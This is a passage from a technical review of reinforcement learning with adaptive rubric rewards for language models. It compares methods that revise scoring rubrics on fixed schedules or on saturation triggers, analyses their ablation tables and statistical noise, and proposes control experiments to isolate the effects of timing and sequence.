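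The delay gives the scoring model time to adjust to the policy's new behaviour. The model learns to make a trajectory's step scores add up to the outcome, for example 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three steps that lead to a correct answer. The outcome therefore still influences the reward indirectly. The gap between the summed scores and the outcome would be a natural trigger for the switch, but Tian, Zhang and colleagues switch at a fixed point in training. Their ablation varies how the model writes criteria but not the schedule.

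*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts HealthBench's criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Its method, ARL-RR, scores answers on only one class in each stage and alternates between the classes in a fixed order. This can separate answers that have the same total score. If B's mention of the milky colour and C's explanation belonged to different classes, B would score higher in one stage and C in another.

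Alternation beat a single weighted sum at all four model sizes, scoring 0.576 against 0.556 for the smallest model and 0.788 against 0.762 for the largest. Lan attributes this to the greater variance of the class rewards. Averaging imperfectly correlated scores reduces variance, and the variance within rollout groups was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. Greater variance can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's normalization cancels any uniform increase in spread. A wider spread helps only if it reflects fewer ties or makes real differences larger relative to the judge's errors.

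To choose the class for each stage, a variant of ARL-RR first trains a copy of the policy on each class with a small part of the data. It then runs the full stage on the class that gave the best result. The number and length of the stages stay fixed.

| Share of data used for the search | Score |
|---|---|
| None (average of five random orders) | 0.712 |
| 10% | 0.718 |
| 20% | 0.738 |
| 30% | 0.746 |

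In all three searches, each class came up exactly three times in 15 stages, so the searches changed the order of the classes but not how much training each received. Lan describes a training set of 4,000 conversations and an evaluation set of 1,000, but no third set for choosing between copies. If the searches used the evaluation set to choose, some of the gain comes from selecting copies that happened to score well on it.

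### One more criterion every hundred steps

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using 13 criteria. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story fulfils the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps, ending with originality. The newest criterion has half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so when all 13 are in use, the twelve older ones have 1/24 each.

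The algorithm advances the curriculum after a fixed number of steps, although a caption in the paper describes it as advancing when the current criteria have improved. Motwani and colleagues based the interval on an earlier experiment in which they trained policies on single criteria for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept rising, while overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. They leave automatically detecting this turning point for each criterion to future work.

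The judge is a frozen copy of the original policy. It compares the eight stories in a group in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Eight good stories can't all earn full marks, so pairwise comparison, unlike reweighting alone, can separate answers that already satisfy every criterion.

The differences still have to be real. If the judge chose at random, the rewards for a criterion would typically have a standard deviation of 0.19, more than half the 0.33 that a perfectly consistent ranking gives. Motwani and colleagues prove that the expected gain from letting a judge pick the better of two answers is

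(average difference in quality) × (judge's accuracy − 0.5)

with accuracy weighted toward the pairs that differ most. If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.05. A better criterion can improve the judge's accuracy, but if the policy writes the same story eight times, the first factor is zero.

The ablations on fiction separate the effect of the pairwise comparisons from that of the curriculum. The first two results columns give the win rate against the untrained model, and the third gives a score out of 100.

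| Training method | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing v3 (%) | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria at once | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Absolute scores, curriculum | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Pairwise, all criteria at once | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Pairwise, curriculum in the planned order | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |
| The same, without extra weight on the newest criterion | 72.1 | 66.1 | 81.4 |
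| Pairwise, curriculum in three random orders | 73.9, 79.6, 81.0 | 51.4, 62.1, 72.1 | 80.9, 80.2, 80.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the pairwise comparisons. With absolute scores, the curriculum made almost no difference. With pairwise rewards, it raised scores by 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing v3, but lowered them by 1.1 on LechMazur. Each FictionBench result consists of 280 judgments on 40 pairs of stories. Even if all 280 were independent, the difference between two results would have a standard error of almost 4 points. The clearest evidence for the curriculum is the model's Elo rating on Creative Writing v3, which is based on comparisons between models and was 1577 with the curriculum and 1195 without it.

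The planned order, from basic storytelling to style, did no better on FictionBench than the random ones. Motwani and colleagues conclude that changing the weights matters but the particular order doesn't. However, win rates for the random orders varied widely on Creative Writing v3, where one barely beat the untrained model. Either order matters more than they suggest or these win rates are very noisy. In any case, the results don't support the idea that a policy has to master easy criteria first.

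The curriculum helped much more on HealthBench than in fiction. Motwani and colleagues used 13 general medical criteria and added one every 50 steps. With absolute scores, using all the criteria at once improved the untrained model's result by 8.26%, while the curriculum improved it by 13.40%. Adding pairwise comparisons raised this only to 14.60%. They suggest that comparing answers adds little because a judge can reliably score medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, one answer at a time. That explains the small gain from comparisons, but not why introducing the criteria gradually helped so much more in medicine than in fiction.

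## Adaptive and fixed timing compared directly

The closest published test of timing is an ablation of RACE. Chen and colleagues replaced its saturation trigger with a fixed or a random schedule and kept its method of sorting rollout groups. The policy trained with the trigger averaged 1.7 points higher across eight benchmarks than the one trained with fixed 50-step phases. But the triggered run also trained the rubric generator much less, so its higher score may not be due to the timing of the revisions.

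### RACE without its trigger

The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. Rubric accuracy is again the score on RewardBench 2.

| Version | Policy average (%) | Rubric accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Random phase lengths instead of the trigger | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps instead of the trigger | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Trigger, but all thresholds stay at their starting values | 72.1 | 47.1 |
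| Trigger, but the policy trains on every group | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Trigger, but the generator trains on randomly chosen cases | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| EvoLM, for comparison | 71.3 | 46.0 |

Of the versions in the table, the one with constant thresholds is closest to purely event-triggered revision, because no controller pulls its phases toward a target length. It beat the fixed schedule by 0.8 points, about half of the full method's lead. Adding the controllers brought the other 0.9 points, but they adjust both the timing and the sorting, so the ablation doesn't show which adjustment helped. If the timing helped, part of the benefit of "adaptive" switching came from a rule that keeps policy phases near a preset 25 steps.

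The trigger also seems to have helped only in combination with the filter, which keeps groups with nearly equal rewards out of the policy update:

| | Policy trains on every group | Policy skips groups with nearly equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 (EvoLM) | 71.3 |
| Saturation trigger | 70.8 | 73.0 |

Without the filter, the trigger did half a point worse than EvoLM's fixed schedule. The comparison is imperfect because EvoLM trains its rubric generator on different pairs of answers. Still, it is hard to see why good timing should depend so heavily on the filter.

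The other ablations are equally puzzling. Dropping the filter lowered the score by 2.2 points, choosing the generator's cases at random by 1.6, giving up the trigger by 1.7, and giving up the adaptive thresholds by 0.9. These losses add up to 6.4 points, yet the complete method beats EvoLM, which has none of the four features, by only 1.7. Either the parts work only together, or the published configuration scored well partly by chance. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times, which makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation, but they don't report how much the three runs varied.

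### Less rubric training, in shorter phases

The fixed schedule alternated 50 policy steps with 50 rubric steps, while RACE's phases averaged about 24 policy steps and about ten rubric steps. Over 500 policy updates, the rubric generator received 500 updates under the fixed schedule and 200 under RACE. The ablation therefore changed the phase lengths, the ratio of policy to rubric training and the total amount of rubric training, as well as the rule for switching. A fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps would have removed most of these differences, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

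The additional rubric training may have done harm. RACE's generator trains on stored cases in which the old rubric failed to separate the answers. If the sorting sets aside its target of 20% of groups, 500 policy updates of 64 prompts each produce at most 6,400 such cases. Each rubric update uses 64 cases, so the generator is trained on each case about twice on average with 200 updates and about five times with 500. The fixed schedule could have overtrained the generator on a small stock of old cases, which would help explain why its rubrics were less accurate (44.3%) than those of EvoLM (46.0%), whose generator trains on pairs that include a fresh answer from the current policy.

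The sensitivity test gives another reason for suspicion. Chen and colleagues kept the trigger but lowered the target lengths to 10 policy steps and 5 rubric steps. The average fell by 1.6 points to 71.4, almost the same as without the trigger. RACE's rubric phases normally last at least 10 steps, so if the policy phases did average 10 steps, the generator would have had about as many updates as the policy, as it does under the fixed schedule.

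All three runs would fit the explanation that one rubric update for every two or three policy updates works better than a one-to-one ratio, whatever decides when to switch. This is a conjecture, since Chen and colleagues don't publish the phase lengths of the short-target run and may have shortened the comparison windows for that run. A fixed run with phases of 25 and 12 steps would have tested this explanation directly.

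Rubric updates could also hurt the policy more directly, because the policy and rubric generator share one set of weights in RACE. Results in *EvoLM* make this less likely. On a schedule with equal phases, its policy averaged 69.3% whether the two roles shared one model or used separate models.

The run with random phase lengths might be a much better control than the fixed one. If its phases averaged about 25 and 12 steps, full RACE's 1.6-point lead over it is good evidence that the trigger helps. But if they averaged about 50 and 50, the random run has the same defects as the fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues do not state the averages, and the random and fixed runs scored nearly the same, which could happen in either case.

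### How firm the lead is

RACE beat EvoLM on all eight benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. It was 0.1 points on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 3.3 on PopQA (factual questions) and 4.7 on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). PopQA and BBH together account for more than half of the difference between the two average scores.

BBH is an unreliable basis for the comparison. When Chen and colleagues halved the share of groups that the filter aims to exclude, RACE's BBH score dropped from 72.3 to 63.8, while its score changed by less than one point on five of the other seven benchmarks. BBH scores either are unusually sensitive to this setting or vary a lot between training runs. A policy trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 scored 71.7 on BBH, almost as high as RACE. Without BBH, RACE's average lead over EvoLM is 1.3 points, and the average loss from shorter phase targets falls from 1.6 points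 to 1.1.

RACE's lead could also have been smaller or larger on the full set of twelve benchmarks used in EvoLM's original evaluation. RACE's main comparison takes its baseline scores from earlier reports and covers eight benchmarks. It leaves out HumanEval+, a programming test on which EvoLM scored 86.2% and the next best method in *EvoLM* scored 80.5%.

Comparing scores taken from another paper is risky because small differences in evaluation can look like differences between methods. Two tests by Chen and colleagues allow a partial check. For their study of collapse under fixed phases, they trained their own model using EvoLM's schedule and tested it on four of the eight benchmarks after 500 policy updates. They also compared the two methods on IFEval, a test of instruction following, using the same scoring for both.

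| Benchmark | EvoLM, original report | EvoLM, rerun by Chen and colleagues | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| PopQA | 30.5 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| GPQA | 54.2 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| IFEval, final answer only | not comparable | 77.6 | 78.2 |

The original and rerun scores differ by at most 0.7 points. RACE scores higher than the reruns on all five tests, by 1.2 points on average, so the borrowed numbers don't account for its whole advantage. However, the table has no rerun for BBH, where RACE's lead was largest.

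The borrowed and new numbers are less consistent for rubric quality. Chen and colleagues report 32.2% for EvoLM and 35.0% for RACE on JudgeBench, another test of whether a judge with generated rubrics picks the better answer. *EvoLM* reports 44.4% for the same method with the same judge, and 36.6% for an untrained generator. The two groups must have run the test differently, so only the 2.8-point difference within Chen and colleagues' evaluation is informative.

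On RewardBench 2, RACE scored 49.2%, which is 4.9 points above the version with fixed phases. But *EvoLM* reached 49.3% on a fixed schedule by mixing its three ways of making answer pairs, so rubrics can be this accurate without a trigger.

All of these RACE results come from one 8-billion-parameter policy and one judge of 1.7 billion parameters. A different judge could change how the trigger behaves. One that gives finer scores would produce fewer ties, so groups would saturate later and the policy phases would get longer. Judge size mattered in EvoLM's experiments even without a trigger:

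| Judge size (billion parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM's policy average (%) | 67.9 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

These averages differ by up to 2.8 points and show no trend with size, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. Changing only the interval of a fixed schedule has about as large an effect as RACE's trigger. Results varied by 1.4 points across EvoLM's phase lengths, and by up to 1.3 points when Wu and colleagues revised AMARIS's shared rubric at intervals of one to eight steps.

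### The same schedule with different revisions

In their video script experiments, Tian and colleagues kept the revision schedule the same and changed the method of revision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately for each of three kinds of video and tested it on 596 held-out requests. GPT-5.4 gave each script 0, 1 or 2 points on each of twelve fixed metrics, and Tian and colleagues converted the points to a 100-point scale. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of video and four training runs for each.

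| Rubric during training | When it changes | Score | Difference from the matching fixed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, fixed | Never | 72.81 | |
| Shared, MPO (adapted) | Five evenly spaced revisions | 71.61 | −1.20 |
| Shared, RARE | Five evenly spaced revisions | 73.89 | +1.08 |
| Per-prompt, fixed | Never | 71.98 | |
| Per-prompt, RLER (adapted) | Every visit to the prompt | 70.37 | −1.61 |
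| Per-prompt, RARE with negative criteria | When a criterion saturates | 75.80 | +3.82 |

The untrained model scored 63.66, so training on rubrics that never changed already gained 8 to 9 points. Revision added much less. The twelve metrics add up to 24 points, so RARE's gain of 1.08 on the shared rubric is equivalent to about one script in four earning one more of those points. Its gain of 3.82 on per-prompt rubrics is equivalent to nearly one more per script.

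MPO and RARE's shared version both revise the rubric five times at evenly spaced steps, so timing can't explain the 2.28-point difference between their scores. RARE selects scripts from all levels of reward, keeps the number of criteria constant and tests each new rubric before using it, and any of these may have helped. RARE's shared version beat the fixed rubric by 0.86 to 1.25 points on each kind of video. MPO scored 2.75 points below the fixed rubric on 2D animation but only 0.57 and 0.28 points below it on the other two kinds, so its low average is mainly due to 2D animation.

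RLER likewise shows that frequent revision can be worse than none. It lost 3.34 points in 2D animation and 1.82 in live action, and gained 0.33 in 3D and stop-motion animation. But Tian and colleagues adapted both rival methods themselves, and researchers generally tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. RLER may also be better suited to its original use, a research agent that keeps finding new facts, than to script writing.

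Because GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and graded the scripts, it matters whether other judges agree. Tian and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compare scripts from RARE and from fixed per-prompt rubrics blind. Both models preferred RARE's scripts for every kind of video. Five doctoral students in computer science also judged 60 pairs, with three ratings per pair. The majority chose RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13, and nine pairs had no winner. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives RARE 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. People could therefore notice the improvement, at least in the training run that supplied the pairs.

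### Why 3.82 against 1.08 says little about timing

It is tempting to read RARE's two gains as a contest between triggered and scheduled revision, since the triggered version gained more than three times as much. But the versions of RARE differ in almost everything else:

| | Shared rubric, scheduled | Per-prompt rubric, triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions planned or made in three runs, one per kind of video | 15 | 3,336 |
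| Evidence for a revision | 12 to 16 scripts for different prompts | Eight scripts for the same prompt |
| What may change | All six criteria | Up to three saturated criteria |
| When the new criteria first affect training | Next step | Current step |

The choice of answers the model reads matters because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A model that reads eight ghost stories written for one request can find the differences that GRPO will use, while a model that reads one script for each of 12 requests mostly finds differences between the requests. The per-prompt version would have this advantage on any schedule.

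The two gains are also measured from different baselines. Fixed shared rubrics scored 0.83 points higher than fixed per-prompt rubrics, so the gap between the versions is 2.74 points when comparing gains but 1.91 when comparing final scores. The wording of the criteria made almost as large a difference, since Tian and colleagues got 1.84 points more from negative replacement criteria than from positive ones with the same trigger. With positive criteria, the triggered version scored 73.96, almost the same as the scheduled shared version's 73.89.

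The comparison with RLER also does not isolate the effect of the trigger, although both methods work on per-prompt rubrics. RARE's triggered version scored 5.43 points higher than RLER, but the dilution of RLER's original criteria could account for part of that difference.

### A fixed schedule with the option to refuse

A method can check the rubric on a fixed schedule and let the evidence decide whether to revise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, tested this arrangement on writing and role-play. Their system revises the whole procedure that produces the reward, including how the judge scores each criterion and how the scores combine. Every five policy steps it goes through the following cycle:

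1. A model studies recent answers and their scores and looks for a fault in the reward. If the evidence is unclear, nothing changes.
2. The model proposes several limited repairs.
3. The system applies the current reward and each candidate to the same recent answers.
4. It adopts the candidate that best corrects the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound. If no candidate improves on the current reward, it keeps the current one.

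When an ablation removed the option to reject every candidate, scores fell from 57.00 to 56.81 on WritingBench and from 65.68 to 63.91 on CoSER, a role-play test. Revising only when the evidence supported it therefore worked better than revising more readily, and the difference was clear in role-play.

This comparison is still only partly a test of timing, because the option to refuse both reduces the number of revisions and keeps out bad ones. A third run that refused equally often but at random could have separated these effects. If it had also scored 65.68, the benefit would have come from revising less, and if it had scored like the run without refusals, from rejecting the right candidates. In role-play, searching well for repairs mattered more than being able to refuse them. The score fell by 3.18 points without the comparison between candidates and by 3.26 without the memory of earlier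 repairs, but by 1.77 without the option to refuse.

Like Tian and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that RLER did slightly worse than a fixed rubric. It scored 56.17 in writing, against 56.28 for a fixed shared rubric, and 59.62 against 59.91 in role-play. These gaps are too small to show that RLER's additions did harm, but the two groups used different tasks and judges, and neither saw a benefit from them.

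Li and colleagues chose the five-step interval to keep the system simple and limit its cost. They leave to future work a schedule that responds to accumulated evidence of failure.

### A control that would isolate timing

A fair test would compare two runs that revise the rubric the same number of times and by the same rule, with only one run's timing depending on its policy's scores. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses this kind of design for rewards. The experiment starts 16 pairs of models from the same checkpoint. In each pair, one model's rewards depend on its answers, while the other gets the same number of rewards, assigned without regard to its answers. Before training, the researchers checked that the second model's rewards were independent of its answers.

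For RACE, the corresponding experiment could go as follows:

1. Train several policies with the trigger and record the length of every policy phase and rubric phase.
2. Give each policy a partner with the same starting weights, order of prompts, sorting rule and rubric training. The partner uses the recorded phase lengths in a random order.
3. Train a second partner with phases of equal length, such as 24 policy steps and 10 rubric steps.
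4. Check that the partners' rubric phases don't happen to start when saturation is especially high.

All three policies would then get the same amount of each kind of training, up to rounding. If the triggered policies still did better, the timing of the revisions would have to be the reason.

The random order in step 2 matters because RACE's policy phases were shorter in the second half of training. A partner that used the recorded lengths in their original order would also revise more often toward the end, so it might do well without responding to its own scores. That finding would be useful in itself, because developers could then work out a good schedule once and reuse it without monitoring saturation.

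The test would need repeated runs. Suppose the average score over eight benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.7 points between training runs (an assumed figure). With seven runs of each kind, the difference between the two group means would have a standard error of 0.37 points. A true difference of 0.8 points, the margin by which the constant-threshold version of RACE beat fixed phases, would be about two standard errors. Pairing each adaptive run with a fixed run that has the same starting weights and prompt order could reduce the noise somewhat.

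An experiment on timing can take less compute when the model doesn't have to learn from the change. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026), which isn't about rubrics, studies a model that commits to a goal at two points in a sequence. The researchers froze the trained model, moved only the second commitment, and tested all six permitted schedules on the same episodes. A frozen policy can't be used to test rubric revision, because a new rubric affects the policy only through further training. The nearest equivalent is to branch from a shared checkpoint, as Tian and colleagues did to measure the effect of a single revision. One branch could revise the rubric when saturation crosses a threshold, and the others could revise it at random steps nearby. The difference in timing would probably have a small effect. In Tian and colleagues' test, 20 steps with the new rubric gained only 0.79 points over training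 without it, and moving the revision by a few steps should matter less.

RARE's per-prompt version is harder to test, because saturation determines both when it revises and which criteria it replaces. Revising at random visits would often replace criteria that still separate the answers, so the content of the revisions would change along with their timing. A test could avoid this by waiting until the next visit to replace a saturated criterion for a randomly chosen half of the prompts. Tian and colleagues' runs visited each prompt only twice, so a delayed replacement would have only one update in which to affect the policy, and the test would need more passes through the data.

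## Whether the sequence of revisions matters or only the final rubric

The timing of revisions may matter less than the last section assumed. Revising a rubric during training might help only because it finds better criteria. If so, training the original model on the final rubric from the start would give the same result, without a schedule or a trigger. But revision may also work as a curriculum, in which each version suits the policy's faults at the time. In that case, training on the final rubric alone should do worse than training on the full sequence of revisions.

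### Two retraining tests with opposite results

Wu and colleagues ran this test with AMARIS. They took the shared rubric from the end of a full run and trained the untrained model on it without further revision. Three other runs used the same starting model, data, algorithm and amount of training. One kept the initial rubric, one revised it without access to earlier steps, and one used the complete system.

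| Benchmark | Initial rubric, fixed | Revised without memory | Final rubric, fixed | Revised live | Share of the live gain that the final rubric recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.9 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 87 |
| HealthBench | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 100 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 70 |
| InfoBench | 85.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 75 |
| IFBench | 35.2 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 36.3 | 82 |
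| WritingBench | 57.1 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 88 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 90 |

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, training with only the final rubric achieved 86% of the gain from live revision, or 90% when each prompt had its own rubric. The per-prompt result is more striking because AMARIS applies a revised rubric only when its prompt next comes up, so the last revision of each prompt's rubric never affected the live policy. A policy trained entirely on these last versions still did almost as well.

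Live revision scored at least as high as the final rubric on every benchmark, but its average lead was only 0.24 points with a shared rubric and 0.17 with per-prompt rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, its lead with a shared rubric was 0.3 points. Repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.95, so the difference between two averages of five evaluations has a standard error of about 0.6. Variation between training runs would add to this uncertainty.

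Wu and colleagues report scores for the live runs and the runs without memory twice, once in this comparison and once elsewhere in the paper. The two scores differ by exactly 0.1 in all 28 pairs, although the setups appear to be identical. Separate evaluations with the reported spread would sometimes agree and sometimes differ by half a point or more, while two tables based on the same evaluations should agree throughout. Whatever the cause of this constant difference, a lead of a few tenths of a point in these tables is weak evidence.

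Wu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the lead to a curriculum. They classified 1,200 training steps from three runs by the main purpose of the revision. In the first 80 steps, the most common purpose was to correct bad behaviour (52.5% of steps). From step 81 to step 240 it was to raise the standard, and in the last 80 steps AMARIS mostly kept the rubric stable (75%). The revisions followed an order, but the classification doesn't show that the policy needed it. The pattern may also explain why the lead is so small, since the rubric changes little late in training and the live policy therefore trains for many steps on a rubric close to the final one.

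*MetaRubric* reports the opposite result for a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, scored here for accuracy, and MMOral-OPG, which has 578 open-ended questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO with a static judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Initial rubric, fixed, with the method's other parts | 9.85 | 21.95 |
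| Final rubric, fixed | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full method with live revision | 13.02 | 26.35 |

In *MetaRubric*, retraining with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gain over the untrained model. The paper concludes that the method works partly because of the sequence of updates. It reasons that requirements emphasized late in training may teach something different when they apply from the start.

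If the sequence of revisions acts as a curriculum, that would explain why the final rubric does worse than live revision. It doesn't so easily explain why the final rubric also scored 1.52 and 1.40 points below ordinary GRPO, because even without a useful sequence, a rubric with clearer wording should have done at least as well as the one it replaced.

### What else may have changed in the retraining

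The rubric is only one part of *MetaRubric*'s reward. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The policy gets an additional reward if a small model can answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. Training prompts also come in pairs that differ in one fact.

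The paper does not specify whether the retraining run kept these parts. If it dropped them, the run differed from the full method in much more than the sequence of rubrics. In a separate ablation, removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on MMOral-OPG, about 31% and 57% of the respective gaps between live revision and the final rubric. No ablation removed the multiple-choice reward or the paired prompts.

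If the retraining kept the other parts, the right comparison is with the third row of the table, which is derived from the reported losses when both wording and weights stayed fixed. The final rubric then scores 0.81 and 0.17 points below the initial one, and the second difference is negligible. The final rubric did no better than the initial one under either reading, but it was clearly worse under only one.

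In the third row, where the initial rubric stayed fixed, the method's extra checks and rewards unexpectedly gave lower scores than ordinary GRPO. They may help only in combination with revision, or the differences may be due to chance, since each configuration was trained only once. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, scored 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard and 25.72 on MMOral-OPG without rubric revision. Changing the training algorithm therefore improved scores about as much as the whole sequence of revisions did.

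### Possible reasons for the conflict

Rubric scope cannot explain the disagreement. *MetaRubric* revises wording separately for each prompt, but AMARIS's final rubrics recovered most of the gain whether they were shared across prompts or specific to each one.

A more plausible reason is that the revised criteria fit the errors of a nearly finished policy too closely. Changes to the weights can have contributed only a little, because in the published HealthBench configuration the base weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the cap on adjustments prevents any weight from rising by more than 20% or falling by more than 17%. The wording of the criteria changed more. For example, the revised PubMedQA penalty for overstatement names two specific claims and may miss other overstatements by a policy that starts training again.

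Tian and colleagues' follow-up on 940 of RARE's revisions provides some evidence on how closely new criteria fit the scripts that prompted them. On the original eight scripts, scores on the new criteria varied in 72.0% of cases. On new scripts for the same prompts, they varied in 52.6% at the end of the first pass through the data and 43.0% at the end of training. A better policy accounts for part of this drop, and criteria that fitted the original scripts too closely may account for the rest. Still, about half of the new criteria separated scripts that the generator had never seen.

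A final rubric can also lack requirements that the policy learned from earlier versions. RARE replaces criteria once every answer meets them, so a policy trained from scratch on its final rubrics might never earn credit for some basic requirements, such as including what the prompt asked for. RACE's rubrics can change just as much. Chen and colleagues found that the checklist for a problem about a rectangle focused on outcomes at step 50, listed specific intermediate equations at step 350, and had been reorganized by step 700. But *MetaRubric* is supposed to preserve every initial requirement, so by this argument its final rubric should have been especially suitable for use alone, but it did badly.

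The judges may matter too. AMARIS scores each answer with a 120-billion-parameter model in a single call. *MetaRubric* uses GPT-5.4-mini and, in its full reward, counts the lowest of three scores on each criterion. Under such a strict rule, an untrained policy could earn almost no credit on detailed late criteria, which would leave GRPO few differences to reinforce. The rewards within each group during the retraining run would show whether this happened, but *MetaRubric* reports only the final scores.

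The AMARIS test is easier to interpret than the one in *MetaRubric* because Wu and colleagues changed only how the rubric was revised, and they covered four domains. Their test suggests that most of AMARIS's benefit comes from better criteria. The result from *MetaRubric* is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one run per configuration, and the setup is unclear.

### Partial tests of the same question

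In the branching test by Tian and colleagues, 20 steps with a revised shared rubric gained 0.79 points more than 20 steps with the old one. The test measures only the value of one revision at one point in training. The revised-rubric branch finished ahead for all three kinds of video, and its average lead is equivalent to about one script in five earning one more of the 24 available points.

The two branches initially differed only in their rubric, so the lead is good evidence that the revised rubric was more useful from that point on. It doesn't show whether that was the best point to switch, because no branch switched five steps earlier or ten steps later, and no run used the revised rubric from the start of training.

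Over complete training runs, RARE's five scheduled revisions gained 1.08 points over the fixed shared rubric. If the early lead of 0.79 points lasted, the first revision alone would account for almost three quarters of that gain. This would fit a method that benefits mainly from replacing a weak initial rubric and less from later revisions. However, the two figures come from different comparisons, and an early lead can shrink as training continues.

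*EvoRubric* (Guan et al., 2026), which keeps a permanent core of criteria, compared starting rubrics on HealthBench. Averaged over three runs, training with a fixed rubric written by a model gave a score of 38.89, and a fixed rubric written by experts gave 41.83. Evolving the expert rubric during training gave 44.64. Better initial criteria therefore added 2.94 points, and evolving them added another 2.81. The second gain could come from better criteria rather than from the sequence of revisions. Training again with the evolved rubric frozen would separate the two explanations.

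*EvoLM* similarly compared training a rubric generator alongside the policy with finishing the generator's training first. The best run that trained both together led by a point, which the paper presents as evidence for training them together. But that run relied on temporal contrast, which needs a policy that is still changing, so the generator's training data differed too. With the mixture of all three kinds of pair, training both together did slightly worse than either run with a finished generator.

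In a blind comparison, GPT-5.4 chose AMARIS's final rubric as the best in 68% of cases, the final rubric from revision without memory in 24%, and the initial rubric in 8%. It also rated the rubric revised without memory above the initial one on all six qualities, including clarity and how well the rubric separated strong from weak answers. Yet revising the rubric without memory during training improved the policy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on the seven benchmarks. Either the ratings are a poor guide to what helps in training, or the criteria improved too late to have much effect. If timing was the problem, retraining from the start on the rubric revised without memory should produce a larger gain. Wu and colleagues ran this test only for the rubric from the full system.

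### Replaying a recorded sequence

A decisive experiment would save every version of the rubric during one live run, along with the steps at which it was in use. New policies, all starting from the same untrained model, would then train with:

1. The initial rubric throughout.
2. The final rubric throughout.
3. A version from the middle of the run throughout.
4. All the versions in their original order, each for its original number of steps.
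5. The same versions for the same numbers of steps, but in random order.

The judge, the other reward terms, the prompts and the amount of training would have to be the same in all five.

If the final rubric did as well as the original sequence, its content would be enough. The sequence would matter if the original order beat both the random order and every fixed rubric. A final rubric may do badly simply because the last few revisions made it worse. Testing a fixed middle version helps avoid mistaking this for an effect of order, because the middle version would then beat the final one even if the order had no value.

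Another comparison would test whether it helps to revise the rubric in response to each policy's own errors. Some policies would be trained on the recorded sequence of rubrics, and others, with the same random seeds, would each have their rubric revised live. If the recorded sequence did equally well, developers could reuse it for the same model and task.

The number of runs needed depends on which published result is being checked. If an average over seven benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.7 points between training runs, the figure assumed earlier for RACE, AMARIS's lead of 0.24 points would need almost 70 runs of each kind to reach two standard errors. The gap in *MetaRubric* is about four points. Even if scores on a single benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that gap would exceed three standard errors with three runs of each kind. Repeating the retraining in *MetaRubric*,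 with the rest of the method unchanged, would be the least compute-intensive way to find out whether the conflict is real.

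## Results in different domains

In medicine, science, instruction following and writing, policies trained with revised rubrics usually score one to four points out of 100 higher than policies trained with static ones. Nearly all of these gains come from methods that revise rubrics on a fixed schedule. Each row of the table compares two results from the same study.

| Domain | Method | When it revises | Benchmark | Static rubric | Revised rubric | Gain |
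|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | EvoRubric | Every visit to the prompt | HealthBench | 38.89 | 45.13 | 6.24 |
| Medicine | EvoRubric | Every visit to the prompt | LLMEval-Med | 52.95 | 53.75 | 0.80 |
| Medicine | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | HealthBench | 34.0 | 35.9 | 1.9 |
| Medicine | MetaRubric | End of each stage | HealthBench-Hard | 9.85 | 13.02 | 3.17 |
| Medicine | MetaRubric | End of each stage | MMOral-OPG | 21.95 | 26.35 | 4.40 |
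| Science | AMARIS | Every visit to the prompt | GPQA-Diamond | 39.5 | 41.5 | 2.0 |
| Science | OnlineRubrics | Every step | GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 38.1 | 1.9 |
| Research questions | EvoRubric | Every visit to the prompt | ResearchQA | 65.83 | 69.02 | 3.19 |
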